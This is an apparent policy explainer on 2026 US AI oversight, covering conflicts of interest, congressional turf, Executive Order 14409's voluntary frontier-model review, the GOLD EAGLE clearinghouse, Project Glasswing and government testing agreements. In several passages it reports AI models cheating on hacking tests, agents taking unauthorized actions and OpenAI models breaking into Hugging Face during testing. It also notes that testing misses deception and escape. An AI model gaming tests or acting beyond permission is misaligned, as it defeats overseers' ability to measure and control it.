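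Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies connected to AI. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers a "sham" that lacked rigorous analysis. His spokeswoman said in *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) that the conflict-of-interest story was false, that the Office of Government Ethics had told him which kinds of AI companies to sell, and that government service had cost him money. Both could be right, because an official can follow every rule and still own assets that his decisions make more valuable.

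xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so Craft's SpaceX stake again gives the firm an interest in a company whose shares Sacks had sold. Sacks had already left the adviser's job to co-chair a White House technology council when he called Trump about the May order, and although ethics rules can limit what an official works on, they can't stop a president from taking a friend's advice.

None of this shows why Sacks opposed stricter rules. His holdings are so broad that most AI policies would help some of them and hurt others. In July 2026 he argued against restricting Chinese open models, saying that restrictions would mainly serve a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in start-ups that use cheap open models might say that to make money, but a libertarian would probably say it too, and Sacks had worked on a libertarian student newspaper at Stanford long before he owned any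 AI companies. Separating the two motives would require a case where his beliefs conflicted with the interests of nearly all his investments.

House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure in the smuggling investigation behind much of the criticism. Compared with Sacks, Burns was treated very strictly for having worked at an AI company. If reports about his removal are accurate, the administration cared less about industry ties in general than about ties to a company it was fighting.

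### Who gets AI in Congress?

Each bill in Congress goes to one or more committees with jurisdiction over its subject, and the chair usually decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. *Turf Wars*, King's study of Congress, found that jurisdictions change constantly, partly because legislators claim new issues for electoral advantage and partly because nonpartisan parliamentarians decide where to refer ambiguous bills. A committee that handles an early AI bill has a better claim to the next one, so committees have reason to compete for AI bills before jurisdiction is settled.

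Different congressional committees cover the subjects AI affects, including national security, energy, finance, communications and employment. If a bill needs approval from four committees and each has an independent 80% chance of approving it, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Party leaders can sometimes bypass a committee, but its chair may be less willing to cooperate with them later.

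Several senators have proposed new congressional panels on AI. In September, Ben Ray Luján called for a select committee that would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate work on AI. He promised that it would "complement, not displace" existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal after the midterms, when he had not yet decided whom to support for Senate majority leader. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates for that post, backed a joint committee with members from both chambers. His plan would also strengthen oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*), perhaps to reassure their chairs.

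Future chairs were less keen on a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics", and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to lead the committee on health and labor, didn't endorse the idea, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, Semafor reported. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't said whether he wants a new committee.

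The chairs have a reasonable case. Their committees already have staff and experience, and some are working on AI bills. Past working groups and special panels on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps, according to the Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. But the existing committees haven't produced a frontier AI law either. A select committee that can only make recommendations would help them coordinate, though it couldn't make a reluctant chair hold a vote.

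Members of Congress have found it easier to set up groups without jurisdiction. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. It can help write bills and respond to incidents, but it can't take a bill away from any committee chair.

Legislators also compete for credit, though Weaver considers this less important than avoiding blame. In June 2026 many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might claim more ownership of an AI law, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Waiting can also get them a law they like better. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, has since been rewriting a bill she had worked on with Republican Jay Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her new version adds audit and disclosure requirements, so she may want the policy as much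 as the credit.

Blame politics makes bipartisan work on AI oversight harder. Weaver (2013) argued in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that politics dominated by attacks on opponents tends to end in stalemate. A member of Congress who helps the other party pass an AI law gives up the chance to attack that party for doing nothing.

Chairs sometimes turn jurisdiction down, too. When congressional investigators arranged to interview Nvidia's Jensen Huang in early December, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee kept his committee out. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that members were "uniquely positioned" to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The chairman may have had a procedural reason, but Trump had just helped Huang get his job back,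 and a Republican who questioned Huang would have risked angering the president by pursuing a scandal that Democrats were eager to investigate.

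## How does cybersecurity cooperation between government and developers work?

Much of the fighting among agencies in 2026 was over who would carry out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June after canceling it once. The order fills three pages in the Federal Register, and most of its instructions concern the government's own computers. Only Section 3 deals with new frontier models, and it doesn't require developers to take part.

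### What agencies have to do

Section 2 of the order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their defenses. The Pentagon and the committee that sets security policy for classified networks had to prioritize protecting their systems, and CISA had to do the same for civilian agencies by issuing binding directives. These requirements make the order much stricter with the government than with developers.

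CISA also had to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also find the security flaws before a criminal does, and a small hospital may have nobody on staff who could do that by hand. The order provided no new money for this, but it directed the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws.

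The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and any companies that wanted to join. If five companies scan the same open-source library, free code that thousands of programs reuse, and find the same flaw, its volunteer maintainers would get five reports and have to work out that they all describe one bug. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that each flaw is real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate patch distribution.

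The Trump administration's clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities opened in July as GOLD EAGLE. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws from several industries and that it relied on existing legal powers and resources. Open-source software providers are also taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

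Section 4 is the only part of the order that involves punishment. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and it creates no new crime.

### The classified benchmark

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to build a voluntary framework and a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' hacking skills. The NSA director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

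The benchmark and its threshold are classified. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European Union's public criteria. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but has to ask the NSA whether it considers a model covered. Secrecy has some advantages, since a company can't train a model to score just below a threshold it doesn't know, and foreign hackers don't learn which skills worry the NSA most.

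A model's score also depends on how much computing power testers let it use, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when testing AI agents. Suppose the threshold for coverage is solving half of a set of hacking tasks. A model might solve 40% of them with $100 of computing per task and 60% with $1,000, so whether it is covered would depend on the NSA's testing budget. AISI also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which can make their scores misleading. Outsiders can't check how the NSA deals with either problem.

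### When the 30 days begin and end

News reports often shorten the provision on government access in a way that changes its meaning. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes access "for up to 30 days before release", and Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* also describes the period as days before the planned release. Most readers would assume this means public release.

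Under Section 3(b), the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organizations that get early access so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes this timing correctly. The order doesn't set how long after that the public gets the model. If trusted partners had the model for 60 days before its public release, the government could first see it 90 days before the public did.

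### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer called Alder has nearly finished a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Alder wants to give trusted partners 45 days with it before selling it to everyone. The table follows the order's text and assumes the full 30 days of government access.

| Time | What happens | Can Alder decline? |
|---|---|---|
| During development | Alder asks the government whether the model is likely to be covered | Yes, it doesn't have to ask |
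| Before day 1 | The government tests the model and the NSA director designates it as covered | Alder can withhold the model, but has no veto over the designation |
| Days 1–30 | Officials use the model under agreed rules on secrecy, security and intellectual property | Yes, it can refuse access, offer fewer days or reject the rules |
| By day 30 | Alder and the government choose trusted partners together | Yes, it can choose partners alone or have none |
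| Days 31–75 | Trusted partners look for flaws in their own systems and repair them | Yes, it can shorten or skip this stage |
| Day 76 | Alder releases the model to the public | Alder decides, and needs no approval |

Alder cannot veto the designation, but the designation imposes no legal duties. The order also doesn't provide for a ruling on the model after the 30 days. If officials found that the model could shut down a power grid, they could ask Alder to wait or add safeguards, but they could not use the order to stop the release.

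Under Section 3(c), the section can't be read to authorize a mandatory license. Congress could still create one, and officials can still use their powers under other laws, as they did with the June export controls on two Anthropic models. Critics therefore doubt that developers can really refuse to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto preapproval system, citing those controls and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

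That fairly describes the pressure on developers, but a company that refuses a request hasn't broken the law and could challenge export controls in court. Alder's choice would depend on how much it needed officials' goodwill. One person familiar with the discussions said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

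### What is known about the August framework

The order only outlines the framework, and the administration has not published the details. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the deadline and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The official acknowledged that unclassified documents don't have to be published. The White House still hadn't released the framework by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

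Everything else comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the White House meetings with companies. The White House didn't let attendees scan or photograph the document, Axios reported, so some of these details may be misremembered.

According to Axios, the framework covers models that are closed-source (the developer doesn't publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is narrower than the order's in one way, because the order doesn't exclude open models. It may be broader in another, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a national security risk even if it is bad at hacking. The NSA's benchmark presumably still decides which models are covered, but one source told Axios that the government was basically relying on companies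 to know when they were building a frontier model.

The framework states that it doesn't restrict open models after release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies that publish their weights aren't sure whether they could submit a model at all, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Axios reported that officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers have good reason to want this because an early version may be weaker than the finished product or have different safeguards. But it is hard to fit into the order's schedule. If Alder submitted its model 30 days before the public launch and the government used all 30 days, the trusted partners would get no head start. Alder would have to finish the model and then postpone the launch.

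During the review, the model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Fortune took this to mean that the developer's own staff would have limited access. If so, researchers couldn't use the model to help build the next one, and the delays could add up. But the limits might apply only to the copy under review, which would be a much smaller burden.

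Officials from several offices would carry out the review, so a developer wouldn't deal only with the NSA. Nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners will be, or whether allied governments can qualify. When Axios asked about this, the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave outside organizations early access to its Mythos Preview model nearly two months before Trump signed the order. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that got access when the project started on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security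 groups.

A partner runs the model on its own code or simulates an attack on its own systems, then repairs what it finds. One flaw that Mythos Preview found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

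Repairing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) follows the flaws that the company found by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
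| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked reports | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and criticized the company for withholding details. Some of the delay is ordinary, since the industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time hadn't passed. But GOLD EAGLE's usefulness depends on whether it helps maintainers write and install patches, because a clearinghouse that only collected more reports would make the backlog worse.

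In Glasswing, Anthropic chooses the partners and sets their security requirements. Under the order, the developer and the government would choose partners together. Officials could then add small banks and utilities that a company might overlook, but they could also favor their friends. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic expanded the project to organizations in more than 15 countries, having already consulted the government. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into a permanent program with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join the program.

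### Testing agreements with the US and British governments

CAISI was already testing unreleased frontier models when President Trump issued his AI cybersecurity order, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI in August 2024, under President Biden, and the Trump administration renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The order's main additions were a central role for the NSA and a connection between testing and early access for defenders.

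According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its usual safeguards might refuse to attack a test network, so testers wouldn't learn what it could do for someone who had stolen its weights or tricked it into helping. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about real threats.

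The center's current duties cover more risks than the NSA's benchmark does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as leading unclassified tests for national security risks, including hacking and biological and chemical weapons. A developer may therefore deal with the center under its testing agreement and with the NSA under the June order about the same model, and it can decline either.

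Britain has a similar system and publishes more of its results. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart in late 2024, and has since published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

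The institute also helps developers fix what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI have let British and American testers attack their safeguards. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that this helps governments learn about the risks and companies learn how to make their models more secure. British ministers have defended the voluntary approach but may not keep it. The AI minister declined to rule out a law on testing after AI agents took unauthorized actions in AISI's tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

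The September accord between Trump and six company heads is also voluntary, but under it the companies check themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls against models hacking or gaining unauthorized access, which is what went wrong in July. At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for board committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

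### Why this kind of oversight is easier politically

The president could create the June framework without Congress's approval. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, software security executive Collin Hogue-Spears called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress." That is roughly right, though a president may be able to require some information. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results, but it didn't make them hand over their models. Trump canceled that order on his first day back in office, and his successor could cancel Executive Order 14409 just as easily.

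The order's subject also helped. Republicans and Democrats disagree about whether AI could escape human control, but hardly anyone doubts that criminals and foreign governments hack American banks and hospitals. Anthropic suggests cybercrime might already cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it notes the figure is hard to estimate. A politician can therefore support better defenses without taking a position on superintelligence. Trump signed the order even though he has called doomsday fears a hoax.

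The history of CAISI is another sign of agreement between the parties. In 2025, the Trump administration kept Biden's testing institute under a new name, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw this as evidence of bipartisan support (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group wants more oversight, so it had a reason to describe the change that way. But a year later, the Republican-led House Science Committee (2026) published a text that would make the center permanent by law, which suggests that Republicans did not see it as a Democratic project.

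Cybersecurity also gives officials something to announce. Unlike a prevented disaster, a patch leaves a record, so officials can count patches even when they can't tell how many attacks the patches stopped. When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, all four officials quoted in its announcement praised Trump or his administration. Officials held a press call about the clearinghouse but kept the framework for reviewing models secret. Blame avoidance would explain the difference, though they also had security reasons for keeping parts of the review secret. Patching can also go wrong in public, and Sean Cairncross lost his job after the autumn's outages.

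The government learns early what new models can do and can use them for defense before attackers have anything similar. Developers get the results of some classified tests, free testing by experts and a say in the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework, and companies had earlier pushed for a 14-day limit on government access instead of the 90 days in the first draft, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The limit ended up at 30 days. Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it.

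Five companies had agreed to let CAISI test their models before the order existed, so they probably find testing useful, although companies also have a reason to praise a president who can hurt them. Testing also burdens them little as long as the review is short and they can refuse it. Smaller firms may see less benefit. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies left out of the briefings won't volunteer for a review they know almost nothing about.

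## What has cybersecurity cooperation achieved, and what does it leave out?

Officials hoped the June order would let them see powerful models early and help defenders repair software before attackers could exploit it. Six months later, there is decent evidence that AI helps defenders find and repair flaws, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic and Britain. The public knows almost nothing about the model reviews.

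### Results so far

The clearest government success comes from the UK, where staff from nine departments met weekly to search their public code with frontier models. They recorded 407 findings and repaired every critical or high-risk flaw they judged exploitable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. The AI usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff time, which was probably the larger expense because the models produced possible flaws faster than people could check them.

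The table sets these results beside Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the little that the US government has disclosed.

| | Project Glasswing | US government | British government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | More than 10,000 serious ones by early June | No public count | 407 findings |
| Flaws fixed | 75 of 530 reported after a scan of open-source code, by 22 May | No public count | Every critical or high-risk flaw judged exploitable |
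| Models reviewed | Not applicable | More than 40 evaluations by CAISI before the order, no public count since | More than 30 models by October 2025 |
| Organizations with early access | About 200 | No public count | No public count |

Anthropic's numbers are the largest, but the government can't take credit for them because Glasswing began two months before the order and didn't depend on it.

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of security, because attackers never use most flaws. By mid-November, researchers had disclosed about 100,000 flaws in 2026, and the security firm VulnCheck knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, puts the historical rate at 5% or 6% in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), so the 2026 figure may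 rise as attackers get to the newer flaws. At 1.4%, repairing 10,000 flaws at random would fix only about 140 that attackers use, far fewer than repairing just the 1,363 known to be used in attacks.

A clearinghouse that picked the right flaws could therefore be very useful, and the government knows things about foreign hackers' plans that most companies don't. Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) mostly liked the idea of GOLD EAGLE telling people which patches matter. They doubted it could divide up the scanning, since researchers who haven't joined will keep scanning whatever they like. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that GOLD EAGLE coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them.

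GOLD EAGLE may also be short of people. Its reports go to a center at Carnegie Mellon University, and Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and is an expert on disclosing flaws, says the center has too few analysts for a program this size. CISA, which helps run the clearinghouse, has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Some critics have their own projects to promote. Dan Lorenc, for example, runs Chainguard, which has started a hub for coordinating repairs. But Moussouris also asked officials to record a baseline for judging later whether the clearinghouse had helped, and they don't seem to have published one.

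### Did the clearinghouse help in the PHP emergency?

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers announced two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers had found the flaws with an OpenAI model. Because the flaws were in PHP itself, even a carefully written website could be vulnerable.

The dates below come from Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, and ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

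| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | PHP's developers warned software distributors, and a forum user revealed that an announcement was coming |
| 21 October | PHP's developers released repaired versions |
| 26 October | CISA confirmed attacks and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to act |
| About 27 October | 11.2 million PHP services ran a repaired version and 32.5 million a vulnerable one |

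There is no public sign that GOLD EAGLE took part. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*, PHP's security team prepared the patches, Linux distributors got them in advance, and the NSA and CISA urged everyone to install them. CISA's staff could have used the clearinghouse without announcing it, but nobody needed help to see that the flaws were real and urgent.

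The main difficulty was getting owners to install the repairs. They upgraded about 4.3 million services on each of the two days after the release, and then the pace fell sharply. Most servers were running PHP 7.4, which had received its last regular update four years earlier. PHP's developers issued emergency repairs for some old versions. In August, experts had suggested that GOLD EAGLE publicize such repairs, among other tasks. The count of vulnerable services is probably too high because some distributors repair PHP without changing its version number. More than 60 million other services don't report a version.

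Only federal agencies had a binding deadline. A hospital or bank could ignore CISA's advice, at least as far as CISA was concerned.

The damage seems to have been limited at first. Alspach (*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, 2026) found no sign of mass exploitation by 27 October. The next day, Corvin (*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to break into a network linked to the US government. A different security firm had already retracted a claim that hackers had used the flaws against a European government. We can't tell whether fast patching of the most important servers prevented worse damage or attackers were slow to act.

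Faster patching can also break systems. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. If a company installed 1,200 patches and each had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Experts suspected that rushed patches had caused that month's outages at banks, airlines and agencies. But Mother Jones found only one outage, in an NSA communications system, that officials had publicly tied to a flaw found with AI. JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft gave other explanations for their outages, and the Federal Aviation Administration hadn't announced an underlying cause.

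### How voluntary is the framework?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The ban lasted about three weeks and covered users in both allied and rival countries. British officials stood to lose models that could help them search their own code for flaws.

The ban can't have been a punishment for refusing to join the framework, because officials didn't finish the framework until August. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also points out that within hours of the signing, Anthropic had promised to help carry out the order. So a developer could support the president's policy and still lose its foreign customers overnight.

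That experience gives every developer a reason to cooperate, even if no official threatens it. Suppose a company earns $100 million a week, 40% of it abroad. A three-week export ban would cost it $120 million, while a 30-day review would cost it $20 million in delayed sales. The company should then accept the review if refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than about 17 percentage points. This would explain why, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the order as mandatory by July.

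Both companies might have accepted the new reviews without coercion, since they had agreed in 2024, long before the ban, to let CAISI test their models. This would be easier to judge if a major developer had openly refused a review and officials had done nothing, but there is no public example of this.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety rule. A ban on foreign users leaves the model available to American criminals and doesn't require the developer to fix anything. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. A binding rule with clear criteria and a right of appeal could leave developers freer than a voluntary framework backed by export-control powers, because they would know what officials could demand. That may be partly why many in the industry were asking for more consistent regulation in July, according to Gold (2026)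 in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

### What does the order leave out?

The June order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, so the NSA's benchmark would miss a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters of the narrow scope can reply that early access works best for software, since a bank may be able to repair a flaw within weeks but nobody can make a population immune to a new virus that quickly. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks under separate agreements with developers. These are good reasons not to have the NSA test for biological risks, but CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, so the order's narrow scope leaves those risks without any binding federal test.

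Loss of control is harder to test for, and the order doesn't provide for checking whether a model deceives its developer or tries to escape from a test environment. Arguably, a model usually needs hacking skills to escape, so the hacking benchmark would at least flag the models most capable of it. But the July breaches also depended on models acting without permission, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Semafor argues that nobody can truly certify a model as safe yet, and that the reviews are better understood as giving the government a head start on what is coming. That is a reasonable argument against safety certificates, but officials could look for unauthorized behavior without certifying anything.

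Those breaches also exposed a gap in when the government gets access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, but the 30 days of government access are tied to a planned release to trusted partners. A company that uses a model only internally may never have to decide whether to offer it for review. Companies train many experimental models that they later abandon, and the government couldn't examine all of them without a large staff and access to trade secrets. That seems a good reason to ignore most experiments, but it is a weaker reason to ignore a finished model that a company uses for months to write its own software.

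The August framework reportedly covers only closed models, and Semafor notes that people familiar with it told Politico it would exempt lower-cost AI. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so officials who test closed models get some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Officials also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. But a developer can withdraw a closed model after finding a problem and can't recall weights that people have copied, so a test before release is more useful for an open model. A few months' warning also does little for people who don't install patches, as happened with millions of PHP servers.

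The most basic gap is that officials can't refuse a release. Loring and colleagues argue that without this power, officials are only observing, not overseeing. The order's defenders can answer that the president couldn't have created the power without Congress, and that the government learns something useful from observation alone. They might add that an administration that had already blacklisted Anthropic could use a veto against any company it disliked.

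Officials could abuse a veto, but Congress could reduce that risk by specifying the permitted grounds for a refusal, setting a deadline and letting companies appeal. Officials had no veto, so they used export controls, which have fewer of these protections.

### Do secret rules favor large companies?

In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it hadn't done so by mid-October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

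This secrecy makes it nearly impossible to judge the reviews. Outsiders don't know how many models the NSA has designated, whether any developer has declined, or whether a review has ever led a company to delay or repair a model. If officials had reviewed ten models and found nothing alarming, the public couldn't tell whether the models were harmless or the tests were too weak.

Just Security objects that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may keep early access, so officials and a few developers could keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely. If one of two small security firms competing for the same customers became a trusted partner and got a new model 45 days early, it could find flaws in its customers' systems while the other firm waited. The law firm A&O Shearman has already advised companies to approach the agencies and seek selection, which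 suggests that connections may affect who is chosen.

Small AI developers have less reason to complain about the secret threshold, because their models probably fall below it and escape review. Favoritism is a bigger danger in the choice of partners than in the threshold. Large developers could also benefit if customers took a government review as a seal of approval that smaller rivals couldn't get.

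The security case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark, because if it were public, developers could game it and foreign hackers could study it. Officials may also want to use what they learn for American hacking operations, and publishing it would make it less useful for that.

The security argument justifies a classified benchmark much better than it justifies an unpublished framework, and it doesn't explain why a company can't read the procedure for becoming a trusted partner. Officials could publish the selection criteria, the rules for handling a developer's model and a yearly count of reviews without revealing any test questions. Drug regulators, for example, publish their approval rules while protecting the trade secrets in each application. The counts might reveal a little about the government's capacity, but that seems worth accepting so that outsiders can check whether the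 system favors anyone.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord that Trump and six company heads signed in September is broader than the order in some ways. Its four commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine, are internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls should cover alignment as well as cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they apply during both training and deployment. The internal team and the board committee are also supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

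Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Sundar Pichai for Google. A later AP story names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signer, but AP's report from the day and Infosecurity Magazine name Brockman. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

As written, the accord covers biological risk, alignment and models still in training, all of which the order omits. A company promises under the accord to make repairs, but the findings go to its own board, so officials may never learn what was wrong. The order lets officials examine a model but not require repairs.

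Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. He told reporters that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Until then, a company that skipped its audit would mainly risk embarrassment, though one that lied to investors about an audit could be liable under existing fraud laws.

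It will be hard to tell how much the accord changes. AP notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. If all six hire auditors on time, they will have kept a promise, but some would probably have hired auditors anyway.

### How well have companies kept earlier promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test their systems before release and protect their model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific actions and searched for public evidence that each company had carried them out.

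The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. They did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. A developer with excellent security might publish few details because they could help a thief. Wang and colleagues could not tell a company that kept its promise quietly from one that broke it. Neither could the government officials who had accepted the promises, unless they got private reports. The September accord could have the same problem, since it sends the auditors' reports to company boards.

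The scores don't show that voluntary commitments are useless, either, because measuring their effect would require knowing what the same companies would have done without them. A company that goes from doing nothing to doing half of what it promised has improved, even if its score is poor.

A closer precedent for GOLD EAGLE is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free government system. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, companies and agencies can use it to share signs of hacking, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. The law protects companies from some lawsuits over what they share. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. CISA attributed part of the drop to one federal agency that had stopped contributing over security concerns. The inspector general also found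 that CISA had no outreach strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

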